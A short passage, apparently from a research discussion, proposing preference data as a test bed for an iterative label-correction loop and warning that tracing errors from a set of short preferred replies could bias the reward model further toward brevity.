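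Preference data would probably be the easiest place to test the full loop. Each label has only one possible replacement, and Min and colleagues trained their reward model on a single graphics card, so several rounds should be feasible. The test would need trusted comparisons in which the better reply is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. If every round traced errors from Min and colleagues' set of short preferred replies, the loop would probably push the reward model further towards brevity each time.
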